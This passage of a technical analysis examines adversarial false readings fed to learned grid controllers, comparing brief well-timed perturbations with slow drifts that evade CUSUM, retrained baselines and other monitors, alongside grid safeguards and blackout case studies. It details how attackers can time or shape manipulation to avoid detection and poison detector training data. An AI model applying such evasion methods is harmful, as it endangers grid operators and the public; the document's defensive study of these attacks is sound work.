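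Real operators may be able to reconnect a line much sooner than the simulator allows, but they first have to realise that disconnecting it was a mistake. The argument is also weaker for false readings that make the controller do nothing, because the overload is still visible at the next time step and the controller can act on it then.

A perturbation stops producing evidence when it ends, even if the harm continues. Later readings are accurate, but they describe a grid in worse condition. In the earlier example, a CUSUM detector with one false alarm a month had a threshold of about 9 nats. A single error of 12 megawatts, or three standard deviations, adds only 4.5 nats on average, even if the detector is tuned to exactly that size. The stateless detector in that example does better but still misses this error more than half the time.

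Extreme conditions also make detection harder because a detector's estimate of normal residual size comes mostly from ordinary days. If a grid is under extreme strain for 20 hours a year, those hours make up 240 of 105,120 time steps, or about 0.2% of the data. Suppose the model predicts less accurately in those hours, so that the standard deviation of the residuals doubles from four megawatts to eight. An alarm limit set for ordinary days would then cause false alarms in 6% of those time steps instead of 0.1%, probably when the operators are busiest. If the utility raises the limit to get back to 0.1%, the chance of catching the 12-megawatt error falls from 46% to 6%. The doubling is an assumption that a utility could check against its own records.

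### An upper limit on the cost of K false observations

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound on the harm from false observations that last for K time steps and then stop. They measure harm as a *safety cost*, the discounted total of penalties for unsafe conditions. Their work concerns teams of learned controllers, but for a single controller the bound simplifies to

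extra cost ≤ B × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴷ⁻¹) = B × (1 − γᴷ) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and B is the most that one false observation can add. The reasoning is short. Each perturbed time step adds at most B to the expected cost, a cost that arises t steps later counts for γᵗ as much, and the controller returns to its normal policy after step K.

With γ at 0.99, a single false observation can add at most B. An hour of them (12 time steps) can add 11 times as much, a day 94 times as much, and a perturbation that never ends 100 times as much. The bound grows almost in proportion to duration at first, then levels off because discounting gives later costs less weight. This doesn't mean that a month-long perturbation stops doing damage.

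By this measure, a long perturbation can do more harm than a short one of the same size, because a perturbation that lasts all week also covers the week's critical moments. The case for brief perturbations being more dangerous therefore depends on detection. If CUSUM takes about six hours to raise an alarm, an operator will probably have discovered a perturbation that began days before the critical moment, but will have no advance warning of one that begins at that moment.

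The bound tells us little about how much timing matters, although it seems to take timing into account. For one controller and one time step,

B = 2εLc × (p + γ / (1 − γ))

Here ε is the maximum size of the perturbation, L measures how strongly the controller's action probabilities react to a change in the observation, and c bounds how much the controller's action can affect the cost. The probability p that the worst possible action leads directly to an unsafe state is higher near a limit. The last term accounts for costs at all later time steps, including those from a line that stays disconnected.

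But p can't be greater than 1, and with γ at 0.99 the last term is 99, so moving from the safest possible state to the most dangerous one raises B by only about 1%. For perturbations of K steps, Zhu and colleagues use the largest p of any state, which removes timing from the formula. The difference between a quiet night and a critical moment could still be enormous without exceeding this bound. The limit on how much one controller can affect the cost is also an assumption, and the experiments used simulated robots and road traffic. The main tests varied the number of controllers the attacker could reach and the size of the perturbations, not their duration.

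### Measuring how critical a moment is

Lin and colleagues identified critical moments by the gap between a program's most and least preferred actions. If π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s, the *action gap* is

c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s)

If three actions have probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the gap between the most and least likely is 0.01, and the choice hardly matters. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the gap is 0.97. For programs that learn action values, Lin and colleagues first convert the values into probabilities. A grid operator could also compare the values directly. If they range from 40 to 43, choosing the worst action instead of the best lowers expected reward by 3 points. If they range from 5 to 43, it lowers expected reward by 38.

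Lin and colleagues used the gap to time their perturbations, but a defender can also use it to decide when to watch more closely, for example by making the detector more sensitive when the gap is large. Suppose a stateless detector normally gives false alarms in 0.1% of time steps, and the operator accepts 1% at critical moments. The chance of catching the 12-megawatt error at a critical moment then rises from 46% to 75%, if the residuals are no noisier than usual. If 5% of time steps count as critical, total false alarms rise from about two a week to three. Using the more sensitive setting all the time would give about 20 a week. When the gap is large, the defender could also compare the observation with a second source or ask an operator to confirm the action.

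The gap's most serious weakness as a warning sign is that the controller calculates it from the observation, so a false observation can make a critical moment look ordinary. A defender should calculate the gap from data that the attacker is unlikely to have falsified, such as a separate state estimate or a forecast from the previous time step.

Comparing the best action with the worst also works better in a video game than on a grid. An Atari program chooses among a handful of joystick moves, but a grid controller may have more than 70,000 switching actions. At least one of them will be terrible at almost any time, so the gap could be large all day, even at moments that aren't critical. It would probably be more useful to compare the best action with doing nothing, or to count how many actions keep the grid within its limits.

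A strong preference also does not always mean high stakes, because a controller can learn to choose one of two harmless actions nearly every time. Action values are a better guide to the stakes, but they are least reliable in rare situations, where the controller has had little training. Krame Kadurha and colleagues avoid relying on learned values by simulating the main options, though the simulation still needs a correct starting point.

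### A critical moment on a lightly loaded grid

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows why the simpler rule of watching more closely whenever demand is high isn't enough. In the final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, a 49-member expert panel attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations, poor voltage control and rapid disconnections of generators. The panel does not list false measurements among the causes, so the case is useful only as evidence about critical conditions.

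Demand in Spain was about 28 gigawatts, far below a peak of 45, according to early figures from EPRI (2025), a US research institute for the power industry. The danger came from high voltage, which light loading tends to make worse, because a high-voltage line pushes the voltage up when it carries little power and pulls it down when it is heavily loaded. The same pattern appeared earlier that day, when voltages fell between six and nine in the morning as demand rose, according to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account.

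The briefing slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), report that voltages varied noticeably from 10:30 and that the French and Spanish operators damped the oscillations. Their measures reduced the loading of some lines, which raised the voltage, but it stayed within the permitted range. At 12:32:00 the voltage on the main network was still below 420 kilovolts, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Spain's upper limit was 435 kilovolts.

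Less than a minute later, at 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation in Granada disconnected. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across several provinces one second later. These generators had been absorbing *reactive power*, the part of the power flow that operators use to control voltage. Losing them raised the voltage further, which caused more generators to disconnect. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the full blackout occurred at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the Granada disconnection.

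The grid had too few ways to bring the voltage down quickly. Operators can lower it by connecting shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to connect the rest by hand, which took too long. Many renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power to the voltage, and some conventional generators did not follow the applicable requirements. EPRI found that fewer large generators capable of controlling voltage were online that day than at any time in recent years. Automatic systems cut off customers, but ENTSO-E says that this could not stop a blackout caused by overvoltage. Cutting demand relieves the lines on an overloaded grid, but here it would have reduced their loading further and tended to raise the voltage.

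Red Eléctrica (2025) also blames inadequate voltage control, and says the cause was not a lack of *inertia*, the resistance of large spinning generators to sudden changes in frequency. Red Eléctrica operates the grid, so it has an interest in how the blame is shared, and it stresses that certain generators failed to control voltage as required. But it agrees with the panel that the grid was short of voltage control, not line capacity.

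This moment was critical because few remedies remained and there was no time to correct a mistake, but a rule based on demand would have missed it. The N-1 rule would have missed it too, because the grid had met that rule in all the operators' calculations that morning, according to Digital Substation. A better indicator would track how close the grid is to every limit, including the high-voltage limit, and how many ways remain to move it away from each one.

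The action gap would have helped only if the controller had been trained to account for voltage. A controller trained for the 2020 L2RPN competition, where the simulator handled voltage, might have detected nothing unusual in a lightly loaded grid. Past data would not have supplied this training, because this was the first blackout of its kind in Europe. The final cascade took only about a tenth of a five-minute time step, so a warning would have had to come earlier, from signs such as the small number of generators able to control voltage.

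## The case that slow manipulation is harder to detect

Other researchers conclude nearly the opposite about long perturbations. A large sudden change stands out on a chart, but a small lasting one looks like the effects of aging meters, seasonal shifts in demand, or prediction models slowly going out of date, which occur on every grid. CUSUM adds up any shift of the residuals in one direction, whatever the cause. An operator who notices that a line has read two megawatts too low for a month will probably send someone to recalibrate the meter, and may never suspect an attack.

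### Surge, bias and geometric attacks

In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011), Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues distinguish three ways to falsify sensor readings over time. A *surge attack* makes the error as large as possible from the start. A *bias attack* adds a small constant error for a long time. A *geometric attack* starts with a tiny error and multiplies it by the same factor at every step, so most of the change comes at the end.

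They tried these attacks on a simulated chemical reactor that runs at a pressure of about 2,700 kilopascals and becomes unsafe above 3,000. It uses ordinary feedback rules rather than a learned controller. The reactor responds slowly, so with no detector in place, a pressure reading stuck at its lowest possible value took about 20 hours to make it unsafe.

The detector, a form of CUSUM, uses a linear model of the reactor to predict each of three readings. At each step, it subtracts a constant b from the absolute difference between a reading and its prediction, then adds the result to a running total. Cárdenas and colleagues set b from 10,000 simulated runs without an attack. For pressure, b was 4.1 kilopascals, so a lasting error smaller than that does not raise the total. This matters little here because 4.1 kilopascals is only about 1% of the 300-kilopascal safety margin.

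They then assumed an attacker who knew the model and the alarm thresholds and tried to raise the pressure for 20 hours without triggering an alarm. The surge attack did little damage because the sum approached the threshold when the reactor was only beginning to respond. The geometric attack was the most successful, which supports the view that slow growth is harder to detect. But even the undetected attacks did not make the reactor unsafe.

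The weak result for surge attacks depends on the reactor's inertia and may not apply to a power grid. When a controller switches a line, the flows change almost at once, so a sudden error could cause damage long before a sum of residuals reaches any threshold.

Cárdenas and colleagues also tested an automatic response that replaces a suspect reading with the model's estimate after an alarm, until a person can investigate. In one test, the attacker halved the pressure reading, and the reactor reached 3,000 kilopascals at hour 23.2 without the response. When the response was enabled, an alarm at hour 10.7 triggered the replacement and the pressure stayed safe.

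False alarms did little harm. The original thresholds produced none in 1,000 runs of 40 hours, so the researchers cut the thresholds to a tenth and repeated the test, which produced 220 across the three sensors. The highest pressure was 2,794 kilopascals in the paper's table (2,779 in the text), compared with 2,757 in the runs without false alarms. But the response starts only after an alarm, so it does nothing about a slow attack that never triggers one.

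### When honest readings drift too

In the earlier CUSUM example, honest residuals averaged exactly zero, and a shift of half a standard deviation took about six hours to detect. Now suppose the honest average can wander by up to 0.4 standard deviations over the year. To avoid false alarms on honest drift, the detector can count only the part of the shift beyond 0.4, which is 0.1. The evidence per time step falls from 0.125 nats to 0.1²/2, or 0.005, and the detection delay grows from 72 steps to about 1,800, or more than six days. If honest drift can reach 0.5, no evidence accumulates, however long the detector runs.

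The same drift has much less effect on a large sudden error. It reduces a shift of three standard deviations to 2.6, which lowers the evidence only from 4.5 nats to 3.4. So the statistical advantage of long perturbations depends on how well the defender knows the grid's normal behavior.

Ageing equipment is one cause of drift that does not come from an attack. Instrument transformers scale the very high voltages and currents on a line down to levels that meters can handle. Varghese and Pal (2025) write in *System-wide Instrument Transformer Calibration and Line Parameter Estimation Using PMU Data* that these transformers degrade with age and weather, and that their errors change far more slowly than new readings arrive. Such an error cannot be detected from the readings alone, because nobody knows the true value to compare them with.

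A common accuracy class allows a transformer an error of up to 0.5% in magnitude. A power reading combines a voltage and a current, so it could be off by about 1%, before counting errors in phase angle. On a line carrying 100 megawatts, a reading two megawatts too low is outside what properly working equipment should produce. But an engineer could easily attribute it to an old transformer.

A gradual change is hard to detect at first mainly because it is still small. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020), a study from outside the power sector, found that its methods detected sudden, complete changes fastest and gradual changes slowest. But detection also tended to be slow when a sudden change affected only a quarter of the data.

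### Slow ramps in simulated grids

Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, tested slow changes on standard test grids with 14 and 118 nodes, using a full state estimator and loads that vary over time. They first used false readings that agreed with one another, as though they came from a different but possible condition of the grid. The chi-squared detector was useless against these. On the smaller grid its total averaged 43.6 with and without the false data, although the estimated voltage angle at one node was wrong by four degrees. (Differences in voltage angle drive the power flows between nodes.)

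They then compared two tests that follow the estimates over time. The first predicts each new estimate from the recent trend and adds up the prediction errors. It detected a sudden lasting change almost immediately, but when the false data changed slowly, the predictions adapted to it. At the slowest rate, this test detected only 10% of attacks on the 14-node grid and 14% on the 118-node grid.

The second test has a fixed reference. It learns from known-good data how voltages and angles across the grid normally vary together, then measures how far each new estimate departs from that pattern. It detected all 50 attacks at the same slow rate on the smaller grid and 48% on the larger one, where it also had fewer false alarms than the first test.

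This is direct evidence that slow changes can defeat a detector, and that one reason is a reference that moves with the data. Both tests analyzed the same slow change, but the test with the moving reference missed it far more often.

The misses may be less serious than they look, because each run lasted only 40 time steps. On the 14-node grid, the slowest ramp had shifted the estimate by less than half a degree by the end of the run. The fixed test might also have detected the ramp on the larger grid in a longer run, but Hoque and colleagues have not yet measured how large an error it needs there. On the other hand, both tests had a target false alarm rate of 5% of runs. With five-minute time steps, that would be about one false alarm every three days, far more than the one a month in the CUSUM example.

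Whether an attack counts as slow depends on the process. *Detecting Cyber Attacks in Power System AGC Using a Drifted Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process* (Du, Wang and Guo, 2026) studies automatic generation control, which continually adjusts power stations to hold the frequency steady. In its simulation of two connected areas, a gradually growing error in one frequency reading never triggered the control room's fixed-limit alarm. Undetected, the error would have lowered the true frequency to 59.5 hertz in 61 seconds, low enough that automatic protection might cut off customers. Three detectors that compare the signals with their normal behavior caught the error in 2.0 to 7.6 seconds. *From Balance to Breach* (2025) reports a similar weakness in simulations of battery storage, where a gradual ramp in the frequency readings led the controller to let the true frequency drift.

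Du and colleagues also show how easily a harmless change can look like an attack. When they doubled the random fluctuations in demand, the false-alarm rate of a learned detector rose from 1% to 59.4%. The rate for their own method, which estimates how the signals depend on one another, stayed near 1%. An operator using the first detector would soon stop trusting its alarms, and would then probably miss a real attack.

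### A year of false readings in a battery controller

Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how a year of false readings affected a learned controller. The controller charges and discharges one building's battery in CityLearn, a simulator that uses real data from California. Its observation contains 31 values, including temperature, sunshine, electricity prices and the battery's charge. With unaltered readings, the building's consumption score was 0.88, where 1.0 represents its electricity use without the controller.

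One pair of attacks tried to change the controller's action at every time step. About 99% of the actions changed, but consumption rose only to 0.91 in one version and 0.93 in the other. This controller chooses among 20 levels of charging and discharging, and a false reading may only move it to a similar level. In grid switching, a changed action probably does more harm, because the second-best action may involve a different line or substation.

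In a much more harmful attack, a second program picked the worst action at each time step, and the false readings steered the controller towards it. Consumption rose to 3.27, almost four times the normal level. But the changes to the readings were about ten times as large, and anyone who plotted the data would have noticed temperatures off by several degrees at every time step.

Broda-Milian and colleagues then tightly limited the changes and attacked a different controller, one that can choose any charging rate. Consumption rose by nearly 10%, compared with only about 3% in a tightly limited attack on the controller with 20 fixed levels, so the controller's design mattered a great deal. When the controller could choose any rate, 97.6% of the changes from one time step to the next stayed within the range found in the true data. A detector that only checked for unusually large jumps would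 have missed nearly all of them.

To find out whether the false readings were statistically different, they used the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a measure of how different two sets of data are. It starts from a similarity score for any two observations x and y,

k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2s²)

which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant s sets how quickly the score falls. For a clean set X and a suspect set Y, the squared discrepancy is

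MMD² = average k within X + average k within Y − 2 × average k between X and Y

If both sets come from the same distribution, observations in X are on average as similar to those in Y as to one another, and the result is close to zero. Resampling the data many times shows how often chance alone would produce a discrepancy as large as the one measured.

This test could not distinguish the tightly limited false readings from the true ones. The discrepancy between them was lower than any that Broda-Milian and colleagues found between two halves of the clean data. But when they applied the same test to the absolute differences between successive readings, it gave a 0% probability that the true and false data came from the same distribution.

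A small example shows how both results can be true. One series of temperatures is 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 degrees, and a second has the same values in the order 12, 15, 10, 14, 11, 13. As sets they are identical, so their discrepancy is zero. But the steps in the first series are all one degree, while those in the second are 3, 5, 4, 3 and 2. Each of those steps might occur on a real day, so a limit on step size would not detect the second series, but a whole series of them would be very unusual.

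The attack left this trace because it calculated the false values separately for each observation and did not keep successive errors consistent, so the perturbation was long but not slow. This test would probably miss a constant bias, which changes the differences between readings only when it starts and ends. More generally, in *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) found that attacks made to match normal statistics are harder for both software and people to notice.

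Even the successful test was a best case for the detector, because it compared the false readings with the true readings for the same year. A real defender can only compare this year's data with earlier data, because the attacker has replaced the true readings. Those data would differ from year to year even without an attack, because weather and consumption vary and people adopt new habits such as charging electric cars.

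Even when Broda-Milian and colleagues compared consecutive months, weeks or days of clean readings, the test often reported two different distributions. It did so even when they compared odd hours with even hours. Season, weekday and time of day all affected the readings. The two halves of the data matched only when the researchers randomly assigned 12 hours of each day to one half and the other 12 to the second. That split works for studying a finished simulation, but an operator can't use it to judge today's readings.

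The test also gives a single result for a whole year of data. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (Flynn and Yoo, 2019) adapts the same idea to raise an alarm as data arrives. The method compares incoming data with samples from a reference set and accumulates the differences as CUSUM does. The defender does not need to know in advance what an attack looks like, but does need a large reference set of untampered data.

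### Baselines that absorb the manipulation

Keeping manipulated readings out of that reference is difficult because operators have good reasons to update it. Suppose the error in a reading grows by 0.1 megawatts a day, and the monitor compares each day's reading with the average of the previous seven. On day 20 the reading is off by two megawatts but differs from the recent average by only 0.4. It would differ by the full two megawatts from a baseline set before the manipulation began.

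Detectors that retrain themselves have a similar weakness. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), which studies how well such detectors withstand attacks that exploit it, describes periodic retraining on newly collected data as common practice in industrial control. It assumes that operators reuse only data that raised no alarm. This keeps data from conspicuous attacks out of the baseline, but not data from a slow attack that raises no alarm.

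A small amount of attack data in the training set can make a detector much worse. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained eleven detectors on data from a water-treatment test plant. They scored each one with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best detector scored 0.881 with clean training data but 0.440 when they added attack data equal to 1% of the normal training data. Three other strong detectors, which judge each reading by its closest neighbors in the training data, also lost more than half their scores.

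Simpler methods held up much better. Four of them, including one that summarizes the main patterns in the data, lost at most 0.068 in any test, though their starting scores were lower, between 0.73 and 0.81. A plausible reason is that a few attack samples can give a later attack close neighbors but hardly change a summary of the whole dataset. A utility that cannot be sure of its training data might reasonably prefer a simpler detector despite its lower score on clean data.

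The experiment is only indirect evidence about slow manipulation. Ozbek and colleagues inserted data from completed attacks into the training set, as could happen through a labeling mistake. They did not test a bias that builds up over months. Small random errors in the stored normal readings had little effect. The researchers also used a single plant and set the alarm thresholds on clean data, which a utility with a contaminated archive might not have.

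Freezing the baseline is only a partial solution because the baseline goes out of date. Hoque and colleagues showed this with a separate set of real grid recordings. Their detector's average F1 score was 0.96 when they mixed earlier and later data in training and testing, but it fell to 0.80 when they trained the detector on the first three quarters of each recording and tested it on the last quarter. Each recording covered only a few minutes, so a baseline could become much more outdated over a year.

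A sensible compromise is to update the baseline only with data that an independent source has confirmed, and to keep the old versions. A monitor can then compare today's readings with the baselines from last month and last year. If the difference keeps growing in one direction, someone should find out why, even if no single update looked suspicious.

### Independent sensors and long-run balances

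Independent measurements can distinguish a real change on the grid from a change in one meter. Several meters at a substation often measure the same voltage through different transformers, and Varghese and Pal use the ratio between the readings to find the meters' relative errors. One high-accuracy meter of the kind utilities use for billing, with an error of at most 0.15%, can then serve as the reference for the rest. The comparisons extend its accuracy from one line to the next. Varghese and Pal tested the method on a simulated 118-node grid and on data from a US power company.

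Their model may also help distinguish ageing from some kinds of manipulation. A transformer's error is proportional to the true value. If an old transformer makes a reading 2% too low, the error is two megawatts when the line carries 100 and one megawatt when it carries 50. An error that stays at two megawatts regardless of load needs another explanation. A constant error does not prove an attack, since a faulty meter can also cause one. The comparison helps only if the attacker has not falsified both meters.

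Energy balances provide another check, because the energy entering a substation over any period must equal the energy leaving it plus losses and the substation's own use. A reading that stays two megawatts too low leaves a gap of 48 megawatt-hours after a day and 1,440 after a month. If the random errors are independent and have a standard deviation of four megawatts, they add up to only about 6 megawatt-hours in a day and 31 in a month.

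Calibration errors limit this check more than random ones do. A meter that is off by 1% on a 100-megawatt line produces a gap of 24 megawatt-hours a day, half the gap the manipulation produces. Both gaps grow in proportion to time, so waiting a month instead of a day does little to separate them. Measuring each meter's usual error in advance would help much more, because the utility could subtract it from the balance and a new two-megawatt error would stand out within a day.

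## The case that safeguards and operators limit the harm

A misled controller causes a blackout only if several other defences fail too. The grid has spare capacity, its lines can run hot for a while, relays act on their own local measurements, and operators can reverse a bad action. If these defences work, one false observation would usually cause some expense and equipment wear, and even five weeks of false observations might do little more.

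### What stands between a bad action and a blackout

In the opening example, a false reading hides a 6% overload for five minutes. Current that is 6% too high produces 12% more heat. Suppose the conductor runs 50 degrees Celsius hotter than the air when it carries exactly its limit. The extra heat would eventually make it about six degrees hotter, but a conductor warms gradually. If it needs 15 minutes to complete 63% of that warming, which is plausible for an overhead line, it completes only 28% in the first five. It would be less than two degrees too warm when the next, correct reading arrives.

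Utilities give many lines time-limited emergency ratings, such as one for four hours and a higher one for 15 minutes. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) point out in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* that operators may use this extra capacity in an emergency. A month of readings that are two megawatts too low might also have only a small effect, letting a line with a 100-megawatt limit run at 102 megawatts, about two degrees too warm.

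The N-1 rule requires operators to be ready for the loss of any one line, and wrongly disconnecting a healthy line has the same immediate effect as losing it in a storm. A wrong switching action can still cause a large overload, and the rule offers less protection if another line is already out or if the controller splits a substation in a way that no one has checked. The spare capacity needed to meet the rule may also be missing if operators calculated it from the same false readings that misled the controller.

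If an overload is severe, an overcurrent relay disconnects the line. The relay sits in the substation and measures the current itself, so a false value in the controller's observation doesn't affect it. Huang and colleagues model its delay in seconds with a standard formula:

T = 0.14 × Tₚ / ((I / I₀)^0.02 − 1)

Here I is the current, I₀ is the level above which the relay starts timing, and Tₚ is a setting that scales the delay. In their model I₀ is twice the line's limit and Tₚ is 0.05. The relay disconnects a line at 2.2 times its limit after 3.7 seconds and a line at three times its limit after 0.9 seconds. It never disconnects the line at 106%.

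Grid2Op, by contrast, would disconnect that line by default if the overload lasted more than two time steps. Because the simulator treats moderate overloads more severely than this relay model does, experiments on it may overstate the harm from a missed overload. However, other utilities may set their relays to trip at lower loads, and a sagging line is still a hazard while it stays in service.

Automatic load shedding guards against a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. As the frequency falls, relays cut off preselected groups of customers, excluding hospitals. With the Texas settings that Huang and colleagues use, the relays disconnect 5% of demand at 59.3 hertz and up to 25% in total if the frequency keeps falling. These cuts happen before the frequency is low enough for generators to disconnect within seconds to protect themselves. But a bad switching action usually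 leaves total generation and consumption almost unchanged, so the frequency barely moves and load shedding does not relieve a line that the action has overloaded.

| Safeguard | What it relies on | Typical timing | Can false observations weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity under the N-1 rule | Advance calculations | Always present | Yes, if the calculations use the same readings |
| Emergency line ratings | An operator who knows about the overload | Minutes to hours | Yes, if the readings hide the overload |
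| Overcurrent relays | Current measured at the line | Seconds or less for severe overloads | No, if they have their own measurement |
| Automatic load shedding | Frequency measured locally | Less than a second once the frequency crosses a threshold | No, if the relays measure locally |
| Operators' reliability assessments | The state estimate | Every thirty minutes | Yes, if the false value enters before the estimator |

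The fastest safeguards are the most independent of the controller, but they respond only to severe conditions. The slower ones, which would correct a moderate problem before it grew, depend more on the readings. Even automatic generation control, which acts within seconds, uses frequency readings that an attacker might falsify, as Du and colleagues showed.

### The dispute over load-altering attacks

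In a load-altering attack, an intruder switches many internet-connected appliances on or off at once. The attack physically disturbs the grid but leaves the measurements accurate, unlike perturbations that mislead a controller. It is still a useful test of the safeguards, because researchers have simulated such attacks with and without safeguards and reached very different conclusions.

Broda-Milian and colleagues summarise earlier simulations of the Polish grid as showing that control of less than 5% of demand could start a cascade if the timing is right. The best-known work of this kind is *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018). A 1% rise in demand started a cascade that cut off most customers in its model of the 2008 summer peak, but the same rise caused one line to fail and cut off nobody in its model of the 2004 summer peak. More lines were heavily loaded in 2008, which may explain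 the difference, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about timing.

Soltan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not fully modelled existing controls such as preventive load shedding, and that their simulated cascades might show only the worst case. Huang and colleagues added these controls and used the relay delays described above instead of assuming that a line fails as soon as it exceeds its rating.

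When Huang and colleagues raised demand by 15% on a small grid with nine nodes, the predicted harm depended on what they modelled. A calculation of the line flows alone showed one overloaded line. A simulation of the frequency without load shedding ended in a complete blackout because every generator disconnected. When the simulation included load shedding, the grid cut off 15% of demand, no line stayed overloaded and all the generators kept running.

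They then simulated a real North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes, which they do not name. A 1% rise in demand lowered the frequency from 60 to 59.875 hertz and activated no protection. After a 10% rise, load shedding began within about three seconds, and cutting off 5% of demand stopped the fall in frequency. After a 30% rise, parts of the grid lost 25% of their demand and the grid began to separate into regions with different frequencies. The grid did not suffer a general blackout, but the frequencies still differed when the simulation ended. Huang and colleagues warn that a grid in this condition is more vulnerable to the next disturbance.

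Huang and colleagues were surprised that a 1% rise in demand could cause a cascade in any grid, and they suspect that the 2008 Polish model did not satisfy the N-1 rule. Texas, for example, keeps at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together, while 1% of its peak demand is about 700 megawatts. Soltan and colleagues had anticipated this argument, arguing that extra demand sends power over different lines than the loss of a generator does, so a grid can be ready for one and not the other. Huang and colleagues accept that the flows differ, but consider a dangerous overload unlikely when the extra demand is small and spread over the whole grid.

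Their result depends on that even spread, and they assumed that every relay works and all operators follow the N-1 rule. Some lines in their model were overloaded before the attack, and they assumed that protection would leave those lines in service. Setting the relay threshold at twice the line's limit also makes a cascade less likely. The true risk probably lies between the two studies' estimates, though closer to the later one for a well-run grid.

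Goodridge, Lakshminarayana and Zocca (2023), in *Uncovering Load-Altering Attacks Against N-1 Secure Power Grids*, tested the assumption of an even spread by varying the location and timing of the demand changes on a standard 39-node test grid with automatic protection. On the version that followed the N-1 rule, ordinary random sampling found no harmful cases in 100 hours of computing, but a method designed to find rare failures found some. Harmful cases are therefore rare, and a study that tries a few typical scenarios will probably miss them.

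"Harmful" here includes any case in which at least one protection system activated. A relay that cuts off 10% of the demand at one node counts, even if doing so prevents something worse. However, the type of failure differed between periods of low and high demand, so a utility that tests its safeguards only at peak demand would miss some types of failure.

Newer equipment can widen the safety margin. In *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025) added frequency-responsive batteries to a public model of Great Britain's transmission grid. With 500 megawatts of batteries, the grid could withstand a sudden rise in demand about 50% larger than it could without them before load shedding began. In a later paper, *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor look for generator settings that prevent overloads after a change in demand or let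 operators clear them while the lines can still tolerate them.

Not all of this reassurance applies to a misled controller, because much of the protection in these simulations comes from load shedding. The spare capacity and relay delays still apply, which suggests that simulators without realistic protection can turn a manageable disturbance into a blackout, including in experiments on learned controllers.

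### What operators could notice

An operator can recognise some false readings without a statistical test. A line cannot carry 94 megawatts if the readings around it are consistent with only 60. The voltage at one substation should not jump while the voltages at neighbouring substations stay constant. The controller's behaviour can also look wrong, for example if it splits a substation, rejoins it and splits it again within a few hours although demand has hardly changed. An experienced operator would also question a recommendation to relieve a line that the control-room screen shows at half its capacity.

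That last check fails if the attacker changed the reading at the meter, because the screen may then show the same false overload. A false reading that hides an overload is even harder to notice, because the controller makes no recommendation for the operator to question.

A five-week perturbation is much more likely to be detected than a five-minute one. Five weeks contain 10,080 time steps, 1,680 half-hourly assessments and 105 eight-hour shifts. If each shift has only a 2% chance of noticing a problem, the chance that at least one notices is 88%. A five-minute perturbation falls within one shift and usually between two assessments. Unless it triggers a visible action, an operator would have to be looking at the affected reading during those five minutes to notice it.

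The 88% figure depends on every shift judging the readings independently. But one shift may tell the next that the meter on that line always reads low, and after that nobody investigates.

Operators can also do more about a long manipulation once they suspect it. They can switch off the controller, send someone to the substation and work from other measurements until they find the cause. After a single-step perturbation, there is no longer a false reading to correct, but operators can still repair the consequences, for example by reconnecting the line that the controller disconnected. They can do this without knowing that an attack took place, as long as they see that the grid is in a worse condition than it should be.

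### Too many alarms and too much trust

Software can check for false readings continuously, but it can produce more alarms than people can handle. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector that makes 288 checks a day on one line raises about three false alarms daily, or 1,051 a year. Suppose one single-step perturbation occurs that year and the detector has a 75% chance of catching it, as in the earlier example of a 12-megawatt error. Only about one alarm in 1,400 would then be real, so an operator who ignored every alarm would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

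During the two-megawatt manipulation, the same detector's alarms would rise from about three a day to ten. No single alarm would be convincing, but over five weeks there would be about 340 instead of 100. Someone who counted the alarms would see the change, even if the operators had dismissed each one.

With 500 lines, a 1% false-alarm rate produces 1,440 false alarms a day, or one a minute. Under the ISA-18.2 standard for alarm systems in process plants, about 150 alarms a day is acceptable for one operator, and about 300 is the most one operator can manage. A limit of one false alarm per line per month would reduce the total to about 17 a day, but it would also reduce the chance of catching the 12-megawatt error from 75% to about 25%. The utility has to choose between missing most brief perturbations and having so many false alarms that its operators learn to ignore them.

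People can also trust automation too much. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it were more likely to miss the event than students who didn't. Some also followed the aid's wrong instructions even though fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

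Both errors have counterparts in a control room. An operator might overlook an overload because the controller recommended nothing, or accept a bad switching action despite a conflicting reading. The participants were students, not trained dispatchers who know their grid and answer for its safety, so the size of the effect could be quite different. Still, it would be unwise to count a person who approves every recommendation as a fully independent safeguard. Approval is most useful if the operator assesses the situation before seeing the advice, but a five-minute cycle leaves little time for that.

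### The blackout of August 2003

The blackout that cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada on 14 August 2003 shows what can happen when operators lose their alarms. It involved no attack or learned controller. A joint US-Canadian task force found that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped working at 2:14 p.m. The operators did not know this and took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

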